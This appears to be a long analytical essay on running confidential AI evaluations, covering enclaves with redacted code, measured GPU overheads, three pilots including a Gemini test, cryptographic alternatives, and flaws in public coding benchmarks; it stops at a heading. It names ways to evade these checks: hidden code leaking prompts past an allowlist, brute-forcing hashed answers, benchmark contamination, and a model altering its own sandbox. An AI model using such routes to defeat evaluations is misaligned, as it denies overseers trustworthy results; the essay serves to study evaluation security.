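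In an AI evaluation, some of the code is secret as well. The model owner's inference code, which turns a prompt into a reply, may reveal how the model is built. The evaluator's code may reveal its grading method, which a developer could exploit. Letting each side read all the other's code would expose these secrets. But if the model owner keeps its code hidden, that code could send every prompt to an outside server, and attestation would only confirm that the enclave was running it.

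The proposed solution begins with mock assets. The model owner can upload a fake model that accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of outputs as the real one. The evaluator downloads the fake model and uses it to develop test code without accessing the real weights. The evaluator can also supply fake questions in the right format. Both parties can skip this stage if the model uses a standard interface.

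Each side then uploads its real assets and code, with the secret parts of the code redacted. OpenMined's software, PySyft, shows each side the redacted version of the other's code and runs nothing until both have approved. The two sides also agree on who will receive the result.

Approving partly redacted code would be reckless without a limit on what the hidden passages can do, so they may call only functions on an allowlist. A program called syft-restrict checks the passages against the list, and the enclave provides evidence that the check took place.

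This is possible because a language model consists mostly of simple operations on large grids of numbers, called tensors. Developers often take these operations from open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. Functions that add or multiply tensors cannot open a network connection. A reviewer can therefore tell that code using only such functions cannot send a prompt out of the enclave by itself, without knowing the order in which it calls them. The redaction hides the order and arrangement, which are the trade secret.

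The allowlist seems sound in principle, but it depends on the list being correct. A function that looks harmless might write to a file that another program later sends out. The allowlist also doesn't address what information hidden code could put in the results that both parties have agreed to release.

The bigger practical problem is that commercial models often contain functions their owners wrote. Google's team decided that removing all of these from the Gemini code would take too much engineering work for the pilot, so the evaluator could not inspect all the code, and the allowlist could not cover it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which ran one of the tests, knew this and accepted the arrangement. The software around the model could still restrict outgoing messages, so there is no reason to think the prompts leaked. But the unchecked code belonged to the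 company that was not supposed to see the prompts, and the allowlist was meant to handle that case.

### How much slower it is

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their set-up at less than 5%, citing a 2023 blog post from NVIDIA. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, independently measured a larger overhead on the same type of Google Cloud machine. On one H100, switching from normal to confidential mode cut total output from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second with the model Mistral-7B, and from 994 to 820 with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

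Wang and colleagues report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, confidential speed. As a share of normal speed, which is how most people would read an overhead, the gaps are about 15% and 17.5%. The wait for the first token of a reply also grew, by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen.

Chrapek and colleagues got results much closer to NVIDIA's figure. They lost between 4.4% and 7.5% of throughput when running Llama 2 7B on an H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. The two studies used different processors, models and loads, so it isn't clear which difference explains most of the gap between their results.

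They may also be measuring something different from NVIDIA's figure, if "computing overhead" refers to the GPU's arithmetic. Verma and Drean summarise their findings as "GPU math is free". The delays come from communication. The processor has to send the GPU instructions, often hundreds for a single token, and confidential mode slows each one. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 microseconds per instruction on a B200 in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode.

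Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of instructions on the GPU and replaying it with one command. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per token step, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode took 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the instructions separately, but only 4% longer when the GPU replayed them from a recording.

Another delay comes after each token, when the processor has to read the GPU's output. Normally the copying happens in the background while the GPU works on the next token. In confidential mode the processor tends to stop and wait for the copy, leaving the GPU idle. NVIDIA's changes to SGLang, a popular program for running language models, move the waiting to a separate thread.

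These fixes explain why the results for Blackwell vary so much. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of 34–39% with the small model Qwen3-8B on unmodified SGLang. With the fixes, a larger model typically lost about 1%. NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0% to 7.5% with the very large Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs with updated software.

| Measured by | GPU | Model and set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
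| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang, long replies | About 3% |
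| NVIDIA | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B, modified SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |

Most of the Blackwell figures come from companies that sell confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Verma and Drean at Tinfoil, which runs models in enclaves for its customers. However, they report unfavorable results too. Verma and Drean found that the delay between tokens on Blackwell rose by about 1% with well-adapted software. With unadapted software, it rose by about 30% under heavy load and more than 100% under light load.

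Even the larger slowdowns are usually acceptable to an evaluator who runs a test a few times a year, though a company serving millions of customers might object to them. If each of the 1,000 prompts produced a reply of 1,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues' speeds for Qwen3-30B-A3B imply a run of about 17 minutes in normal mode and 20 in confidential mode. Loading the model also takes longer, because confidential mode cut the transfer speed in the Blackwell tests from over 50 GB a second to between 3.5 and 11. At those speeds, filling the 183 GB of usable memory on a B200 would take between 17 and 52 seconds, instead of less than four.

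Adapting the model owner's software is likely to cost more than the extra computing time. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, and the fastest Blackwell results needed changes to the software that runs the model. An evaluator with a small model could run it without a GPU, which would also avoid the problem of unencrypted GPU memory. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B entirely on an Intel processor under TDX and lost 5.5–10.7% of throughput compared with the same processor in normal mode. But the much larger 70B version took longer than their target of 200 milliseconds to generate each token, so this is not a realistic way to test the biggest models.

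## What the trials with enclaves have shown

Three trials have tried to test, at least in part, whether two organisations can agree on a secret test, load their secrets into one machine and get a result that both accept, which speed tests can't show. OpenMined ran the first in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Researchers at the University of Cambridge built the second in 2025, and Google DeepMind announced the third in August 2026.

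### The 2024 pilot, with nothing secret in it

Both sides of the 2024 pilot used stand-ins, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old and freely available language model, instead of one of its own. The institute provided five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, instead of confidential questions. This was a sensible way to start because a leak would have harmed nobody.

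Each organisation ran its own server, which held its asset and a mock version of it. The enclave ran on a third machine, rented from Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. A researcher wrote the test code using only the mock versions, then submitted it with rules about its inputs, its outputs and how it could run. After both organisations had read and approved the code, their servers sent the real assets to the enclave over an encrypted channel. The researcher received the result and the enclave shut down.

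With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, and the people involved took the rest.

That is encouraging, but a real evaluation would probably take much longer than 28 minutes. Five rows of data and a short program for a well-known public model are very easy to review. The 28 minutes also exclude any work done before the call. Trask and colleagues say they meant to assess how long each organisation needed to get internal approval, but they give no figure. For a valuable commercial model, the lawyers and security staff would likely need much more than half an hour.

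The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which the pilot did not try to hide. Some participants felt that the process showed them too much technical detail, and they asked for something like the padlock icon that web browsers use for a secure connection. Each organisation also had to change its firewall to let in the other's traffic, which security teams tend to dislike. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined says it has since worked on practical problems such as avoiding new holes in a firewall. It also concedes that the 2024 pilot missed the main goal of having two organisations protect assets that were actually confidential.

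### Attestable Audits and the switched model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to keep the questions secret and let customers check that a developer is selling the same model it submitted for testing.

In one design, an auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and the questions. The auditor and the developer then encrypt their own material and upload it to an enclave, which runs the test and produces a single overall score. The enclave signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log. The hash of the questions commits the auditor to one set without revealing it.

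When a customer later uses the model, the developer runs it in another enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log and signs each reply. This gives the customer evidence that the reply came from the model that earned the published score. However, the developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves all the time, which is a much bigger commitment than using one for an occasional test.

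The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues therefore chose a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compressed it to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which tested answering multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), summarising text and responding to toxic messages. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and the 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

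| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, similar to what Chrapek and colleagues found for Intel processors. It roughly doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent an eight-core machine to give the enclave four cores. Running without a GPU raised the cost far more. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of using a GPU, but that ratio matches the four-core run without an enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run.

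At 1.84 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with about 8 minutes on the GPU. One FrontierMath problem that used its full allowance of a million tokens would take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues accept that the prototype suits small, hand-written test sets. They expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, but the later measurements on the H100 showed throughput losses below 20%, which suggests that their estimate was too pessimistic.

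Schnabl and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the compression and a smaller context size (the amount of text the model can take in at once). The enclave doesn't seem to be the cause, since the compressed model did about as badly without one. The gap is a problem for their scheme because a developer whose full model is too big for the enclave can test a compressed version, with a signed statement that the enclave made it from the full model. That statement proves where the compressed model came from, but a difference of 7.5 percentage points on MMLU suggests that the compressed model's score may be a poor guide to the full model's.

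Using Nitro also weakens one of the best arguments for enclaves, which is that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to read the data. With Nitro, Amazon fills both roles. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makes of enclave, so that people can choose which manufacturer's signature to believe. They point out that this makes the score more trustworthy but the data less safe, because breaking any one enclave would expose the questions, so it seems a poor choice for a secret test set.

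Attestable Audits shows that the software can be built, but its prototype involved no outside evaluator or developer with something to lose. The same small team ran everything, using public benchmarks and a public model.

### The Gemini pilot

Google's pilot was the first of the three trials in which both the developer and the testers had real secrets to protect. Two outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI first used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private test set, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

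AILuminate checks whether a model responds badly to dangerous or abusive requests. Its first version had 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories, according to MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026). MLCommons administers the test privately and keeps reserve prompts to swap in, but still expects the benchmark to become less useful over time.

The pilot used prompts from this reserve, which no model had processed before. They covered chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The people who supplied them had signed non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons had not shared them widely, even with the working groups that defined the hazards. An ordinary API test would have ended the prompts' secrecy on first use. If the enclave worked as intended, MLCommons can use them again on Google's next model.

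Trask and colleagues mention that MedPerf, MLCommons' medical platform, has also tested encrypted models for medical imaging in Confidential Space, the Google Cloud service that the Gemini pilot used.

The test ran on one Google Cloud machine with an H100 and an Intel processor protected by TDX. Google streamed the model's weights into the enclave when the enclave started. The prompts reached the model through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, so that last step didn't use a network. AVERI encrypted the prompts beforehand and decrypted the replies afterwards. Its own staff judged the replies, which avoided sending them in plain text to another company's grading model. OpenMined says that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the replies.

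Google and OpenMined both call the model "frontier class", which seems generous for a light model that fits on one GPU. But it is a commercial product whose weights Google keeps secret, so the pilot is more informative than the two earlier trials. It shows that a large developer's legal, security and engineering teams can agree to such a test with outsiders. Google took only a modest risk, though, because the enclave was in its own cloud and the weights never had to go to a machine that another company controlled.

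### Missing scores and timings

Trask and colleagues do not report how Gemini scored, how many prompts AVERI or the Singapore institute used, or how long the tests took, and they did not measure the overhead. They name version 1.0 of AILuminate in one place and version 1.4 in another.

This may be reasonable, since the pilot was a test of the method and an evaluator may prefer not to publish scores from a partial run. But without timings, readers can't tell whether approving a test has become faster since 2024. Trask and colleagues say only that the early trials needed a lot of coordination between people, and that they would like future users to need almost none.

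AVERI could also have sent some public prompts to both the enclave and Google's commercial API, then checked whether the replies were similar. This would have been useful because attestation can show which software an enclave is running, but Google supplied the weights, and Trask and colleagues describe no check that they were the ones its customers use. The published hashes in Attestable Audits are meant to provide that kind of check, but the Gemini pilot concentrated on secrecy and left it out.

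All the main accounts of the pilot come from organisations that took part, including separate posts by AVERI and MLCommons. Google was also one of PySyft's early funders. The accounts may still be accurate, but nobody outside the project has confirmed them yet.

### How much AVERI had to trust Google

According to the pilot's paper, outsiders could not inspect all of Gemini's code or reproduce the operating system's builds, and Google's own services checked and signed the attestation report.

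Any one of these gaps might be tolerable with an independent host, but here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. A dishonest Google could in principle have approved an enclave running different software without help from Intel or NVIDIA. The usual argument that two companies would have to collude is therefore much weaker here.

There is no sign that Google did this, and seeing some safety prompts would hardly have been worth the risk. Trask and colleagues write in their abstract that the method provides "cryptographic guarantees" that the model owner doesn't receive the prompts, but in this run the guarantee depended partly on Google's honesty.

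The pilot looks much better as a defence against accidents, such as a forgotten log, than against cheating by Google. The prompts were supposed to stay encrypted everywhere outside the enclave, so Google's usual logs should have contained nothing useful. This benefit requires the software to work as designed, but doesn't require AVERI to be able to prove that it did. An evaluator who mostly trusts Google but worries about its record-keeping therefore gets protection that zero data retention can't offer.

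The 2024 pilot had the stronger arrangement in two respects. Its enclave was in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft owned neither the model nor the questions. Both sides could also read all the evaluation code before approving it. (Microsoft did help to check the attestation for its own cloud, so that part was no more independent.) But the 2024 pilot had no secrets to protect. The Gemini pilot involved real secrets, and its host had an interest in them. None of the three trials combined real secrets with a neutral host and code that both sides could check.

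Some of these gaps look fairly easy to close. The evaluator could check the attestation report itself against Intel's and NVIDIA's certificates, or pay an auditor to do so. The operating system needs a build process that outsiders can repeat without Google's private signing keys. Replacing the proprietary parts of Gemini's code would take more work than Google was willing to do for the pilot. Moving the test to another company's cloud may be the hardest change, because Google would have to put its weights in a competitor's data center and rely on the same enclave it asks evaluators to trust. Agreeing to this would be good evidence that Google believes in the technology.

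### Larger models, agents and deeper access

All three trials used models that fit on one machine with at most one GPU. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 GB for its weights alone, which requires at least 13 H100s. Trask and colleagues name clusters of H100s or B200s with encrypted connections as their next step. The speed tests on eight B200s suggest that the hardware can run somewhat smaller models this way, but those tests had no second party and no secret questions. In their 2024 report, Trask and colleagues also warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about a model, so a developer may have its own reasons to hesitate over a larger cluster.

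The lack of tests with agents is a bigger gap, since many of the most important dangerous-capability tests now involve them. In the trials, the model only answered prompts. An agent has to run commands, read the results and continue, perhaps for hours. It may also need to reach other computers, but an enclave for secret tests is supposed to send out as little as possible. The evaluator could put the tools and target computers inside the enclave, though both sides would then have to trust a lot more software. It could instead keep them on its own machines and exchange encrypted commands with the enclave, but it would need to be sure that hidden code could not use that connection to send the questions elsewhere. Both approaches seem possible, and the trials tested neither.

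Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with tests of very capable models in areas such as cybersecurity. They write that if a model tried to change its own weights, its sandbox or the software around it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This doesn't follow from the mechanism they describe. The hashes record each layer of software as it loads, and Trask and colleagues' own example of a remote login service shows that someone can change a program after the enclave has produced its report. Stopping a misbehaving model would require checking the software continuously as it runs, which the pilot did not demonstrate.

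Some evaluators want to study a model's activations as well as its replies. These are the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, and evaluators may read them or alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes. Trask and colleagues say that many evaluators now require, and get, direct access to the weights for such tests, though usually only if they have a close relationship with the developer. An enclave could in theory run the analysis without giving anyone a copy of the weights. The 2024 report suggested building on NNsight, a software library for examining a model's internals. But detailed internal measurements can reveal how a model works, so the developer would want tighter limits on these results than on ordinary text.

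NIST has announced a collaboration that will use PySyft for evaluations with sensitive data. It may soon provide more evidence about how such evaluations work in practice, and NIST intends to use the findings to inform voluntary standards.

More trials of the same kind, however, would provide little evidence of how well enclaves protect against a hostile host. None of the three included an attempt to break into the enclave, and evaluators cannot tell from an ordinary run whether somebody secretly read the questions. An evaluator could plant a made-up fact in its prompts and check whether the developer's later models reproduce it, but this would catch only a leak that reached the training data. In a better trial, a team of attackers would try to recover the prompts using the same access to the machine as the host.

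## The case for cryptography in place of trusted hardware

An enclave has to decrypt the questions before the model can answer them, so anyone who breaks into it can read them. Some cryptographic methods avoid this risk because the readable questions never reach the host's machine. Even if the host opened the machine and copied everything in its memory, it would learn nothing about the questions.

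The main argument for cryptography is that it replaces trust in a chip vendor with reliance on mathematical problems that researchers have tried for decades to solve, such as breaking the AES encryption standard. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that enclaves only move the user's trust to the vendor's root keys, firmware and resistance to side channels, and that they work only on particular chips. Cryptographic software still has to be free of serious mistakes, but outsiders can inspect it, unlike most of a chip's firmware.

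### Computing on shares

Secure multiparty computation lets organisations compute a result from their combined private data without showing that data to each other. One method, secret sharing, splits each number into random-looking pieces.

Suppose the evaluator's question contains the number 7, which the model needs to multiply by a weight of 12. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 107 counts as 7. The evaluator splits 7 into 62 and 45, keeps the 62 and sends the 45 to the model owner. The 45 reveals nothing about the 7, because any secret from 0 to 99 is equally consistent with it. The model owner splits its weight in the same way.

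To add the two secrets, each side just adds the shares it holds. Multiplying them also requires two random helper numbers and their product, which are prepared in advance and split into shares so that neither side knows any of the three.

| | Evaluator's share | Model owner's share | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| Weight | 33 | 79 | 12 |
| First helper | 20 | 11 | 31 |
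| Second helper | 90 | 68 | 58 |
| Product of the helpers | 35 | 63 | 98 |

1. The two sides work out the question minus the first helper, which is 76, and the weight minus the second helper, which is 54. They can safely reveal these results to each other because the random helpers disguise the secrets.
2. Each side takes its share of the product, adds 76 times its share of the second helper, and adds 54 times its share of the first helper. The evaluator also adds 76 × 54.
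3. The evaluator ends up with 59 and the model owner with 25. Together these make 84, which is 7 × 12.

A language model needs billions of such multiplications for each token, plus more complicated protocols for steps that aren't simple arithmetic. Throughout, each side's machine holds only shares of the prompt, the weights and the reply. At the end, the two sides combine the shares of whatever they agreed to reveal, which could be just the score. Both sides need to know the model's architecture.

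The fastest systems assume that both sides follow the agreed protocol, which cryptographers call semi-honest behaviour. That assumption fits poorly when the evaluator is worried about a dishonest developer. But these systems still protect the questions better than a no-logging promise does, because a developer that follows the protocol cannot read the questions even if it saves every message. Researchers are also working on systems that withstand active cheating, such as SHARK, which *FuseFSS* (2026) mentions.

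### What TRUCE measured

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) ran the same tests on a trusted third party's machine, in an enclave, and with EzPC, a multiparty computation system. All three setups used H100 GPUs.

| Model | Third party, seconds per sample | Enclave, seconds per sample | EzPC, seconds per sample | Data EzPC exchanged over the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.32 | 1,442 GB |
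| Airavata | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.2 | 75,711 GB |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0530 | 0.0535 | 12.3 | 198,997 GB |

EzPC was about 230 times slower than the third party's machine on Llama 2 7B. At these speeds, the full test of 5,153 samples would take about 17.6 hours instead of 4.5 minutes. Rajore and colleagues call this overhead "tractable", and an evaluator could leave the test running overnight.

Communication is a bigger problem. Each Llama sample required about 39 GB of traffic, and the two machines had a 24-gigabit connection. Over a one-gigabit connection between two organisations, the traffic for one sample could take up to five minutes, and the whole test more than two weeks. The test, LAMBADA, also requires only the last word of a passage, while a long reply needs another pass through the model for every token.

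Protocols have improved since 2024, but it isn't clear how much cheaper the same test would be now. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still describes the overhead as significant and communication as a large part of it. According to *FuseFSS*, the fastest GPU systems need substantial engineering for each type of operation, so a developer with an unusual architecture might have to pay for new protocols as well as a slow run.

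### Computing on encrypted questions

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The evaluator could encrypt the 7 with a key that only it holds. The model owner's server would multiply the encrypted number by 12 and return an encrypted result, which the evaluator would decrypt as 84.

The model owner keeps the weights on its own machine and sees only encrypted questions, though it can see their number and size. The evaluator receives the reply but never sees the weights. This arrangement is closer than multiparty computation to how companies already serve their models, because the two sides don't have to exchange messages at every step.

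The computation is very heavy because encrypted data takes up much more space and can go through only a limited number of operations before the server has to refresh it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on one H100 with a 128-token input. That is impressive progress, and 128 tokens is enough for a short multiple-choice question. But the model is small by commercial standards, and tests such as FrontierMath need much longer runs.

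### Proving which model produced the score

An evaluator who receives a correctly decrypted reply still doesn't know which model produced it. A zero-knowledge proof can provide evidence of which model was used. It lets a checker verify that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first full demonstration of verifiable evaluation for general machine learning models. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that a checker can verify without contacting the prover again. The model owner publishes a hash of the model's weights, runs the model on a test set, and produces a proof for each output that a model with that hash generated it from the given input. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score, or the owner can combine them into one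 proof that reveals only the score. A customer can later ask for a proof that a particular reply came from the same model. The Gemini pilot had no check of this kind.

The proof protects the weights, but it doesn't hide the questions from the model owner. South and colleagues' main design uses public questions. They also suggest a version for private benchmarks, in which outsiders would see only a hash of the test set. But the prover would still run the model normally and produce the proof afterwards, so it would see every question in plain text. A proof also can't show that the owner didn't train the model on those questions.

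The early proofs were slow. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, and a single proof took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes.

The largest model whose inference had been proved by November 2026 appears to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. Anthropic and its collaborators did this with a research prototype called FlashProve. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to verify on an ordinary processor. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours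 to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

Proving still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally, but that is practical for an occasional test. At FlashProve's speed, proofs for 1,000 prompts of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU.

A more serious limitation is that FlashProve's proofs apply to an integer-arithmetic copy of the model, while commercial systems normally use floating-point numbers. The copy always picks the most likely next token, whereas ordinary services often choose at random among likely ones. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from conventional inference matched the copy's top choice at every position. By default, a proof covers only one token, which would be enough for a multiple-choice answer. A looser setting checks every token but allows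 some deviation.

Other systems make different compromises:

- Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved Qwen2.5-32B on contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, and each proof covers the whole reply, including any random sampling. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.
- Song checks random samples of the ordinary floating-point computation, which avoids the integer copy. At the default settings, though, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass.
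- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also relies on sampling. It can commit to a full run in 5.8 milliseconds, while an older proof system took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama 2 7B. Its proofs include some of the model's weights.

### Hash commitments

The model owner may also distrust the evaluator, who could change the test set after seeing the scores, for example by dropping questions that a favoured model got wrong. A hash commitment guards against this with little computation. The evaluator adds a long random number to the test file and publishes a hash of the combined data before the run. In a dispute, the evaluator can show the file and the random number to an auditor, who checks that they produce the same hash. The hash doesn't reveal the questions, and the random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the file's contents.

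Rajore and colleagues extend this to checking the quality of a secret test. The evaluator commits to each question and answer separately, and the auditor picks 100 at random to open. If fewer than 95% of the items are good, the chance that all 100 pass is below 0.6%. The auditor reads those 100 items, which may be unacceptable for a hazardous test set. The evaluator must also show that the actual test used the committed questions, not another set swapped in after the audit.

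### Publishing hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions in plain text alongside hashes of the correct answers. A developer can then test its own model by hashing each reply and looking for a match, without receiving an answer key. Several experts answer each question independently and submit only hashes, so the organiser can discard questions the experts disagree on without reading their answers.

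The weakness is that anyone with the public file and a list of plausible answers can guess until a match confirms the right one. A yes-or-no question takes at most two guesses.

Bricman suggests two defences. The first is to use a slow hash function, set to take about a minute per guess on one processor core. The second is to include the question in the hash, so that an attacker can't use one prepared table of hashed answers for every question.

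These defences work well only if the answer is hard to guess. An attacker could still find the answer to a four-option question in four minutes at most. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take about a week on one core, but less than two hours on 100 cores. An attacker can also use a language model to rank the answers and try the most likely ones first. If the right answer is usually among the first 100, one core will usually find it in less than two hours, so the protection gets weaker as models improve.

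The format also requires a single exact answer, because only an identical reply gives a matching hash. A question could ask for a chemical's standard name but not for a synthesis procedure that an expert would grade with a rubric. The developer could also lie about its score. And the questions are public, so they can draw attention to dangerous topics. Hashmarks therefore seem useful for developers testing their own models on obscure facts, but they can't replace a secret test set.

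### Using cryptography for the small steps

Commitments take almost no computation, while running a whole model under encryption takes a great deal. A sensible compromise is to run the model in an enclave and use cryptography for the steps around it. Rajore and colleagues describe a version in which the evaluator publishes a commitment and sends the questions to the enclave, which checks them against the commitment before running the test. Attestable Audits works in a similar way.

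An evaluator could also ask for zero-knowledge proofs on a sample of the prompts, with the prover running inside the enclave. If someone later broke the enclave, the questions would leak, but the proofs would still be valid evidence of which model answered those prompts. Secret sharing could split the key that decrypts the test file so that no single employee could release the questions. This would take little computation because a key is only one number.

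In all these hybrids, the secrecy of the questions during the run still depends on the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose strengthening the chip's protection with an openly published design whose tamper-proof enclosure wipes its secrets if anyone interferes with it. They list mutually private evaluations among its uses. However, the design would require new hardware, and they warn that early versions may have to compromise on security.

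## The case against secret test sets

Some critics think test questions should not be kept hidden at all, whether by contracts, enclaves or cryptography, because outsiders cannot correct a test set they cannot read. Attestation can show that the agreed grading program ran, and a hash can show that nobody swapped the questions, but an answer key with errors would pass both checks.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a 41-question benchmark with a fixed grading program that marked correct answers wrong if their wording was not on its list. Adding the missing wordings turned 46 wrong marks into right ones. On one question, the program gave credit only to answers that included a detail the question hadn't asked for. Models from three companies happened to include it and got all 12 of the correct marks, while models from the other three companies got none. An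 enclave would have produced the same unfair result with a valid signature.

### SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed evidence of how bad a respected test can be comes from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the old code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experienced engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, so it should have had unusually few faulty problems.

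In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems (27.6% of the set), which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

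- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected working fixes over details of how the programmer had written them. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description left out. One description covers a single bug, but its tests cover three.
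- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% error rate covers only problems that OpenAI picked because its model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. That is still a lot, because a model that solved all the others would score only 84%, and the best models score about 81%.

OpenAI also found signs that models had been trained on some of the problems. It became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. It then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID number. Because GPT-5 was given the solutions, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed them. The results show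 that the models had been trained on some problems, but not how many points this added to their scores.

Both sides of the argument can cite this audit. OpenAI could print its examples for anyone to check because the problems were public, but publication is probably also how the answers got into the training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and called for more privately written tests, which a critic of secrecy would be unlikely to recommend.

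### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group looked for flaws that the filter had missed. Some flaws raised models' scores because the tests were too thin to catch an incomplete fix.

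Outsiders can make their own count because these tasks are public. One person reports in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that they audited the whole set and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. They told the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply, so publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the errors. SWE-Bench Pro also has tasks from private code repositories. These may well have similar flaws because the same automatic process produced them, but OpenAI's figures cover only the public tasks.

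### FrontierMath's 42%

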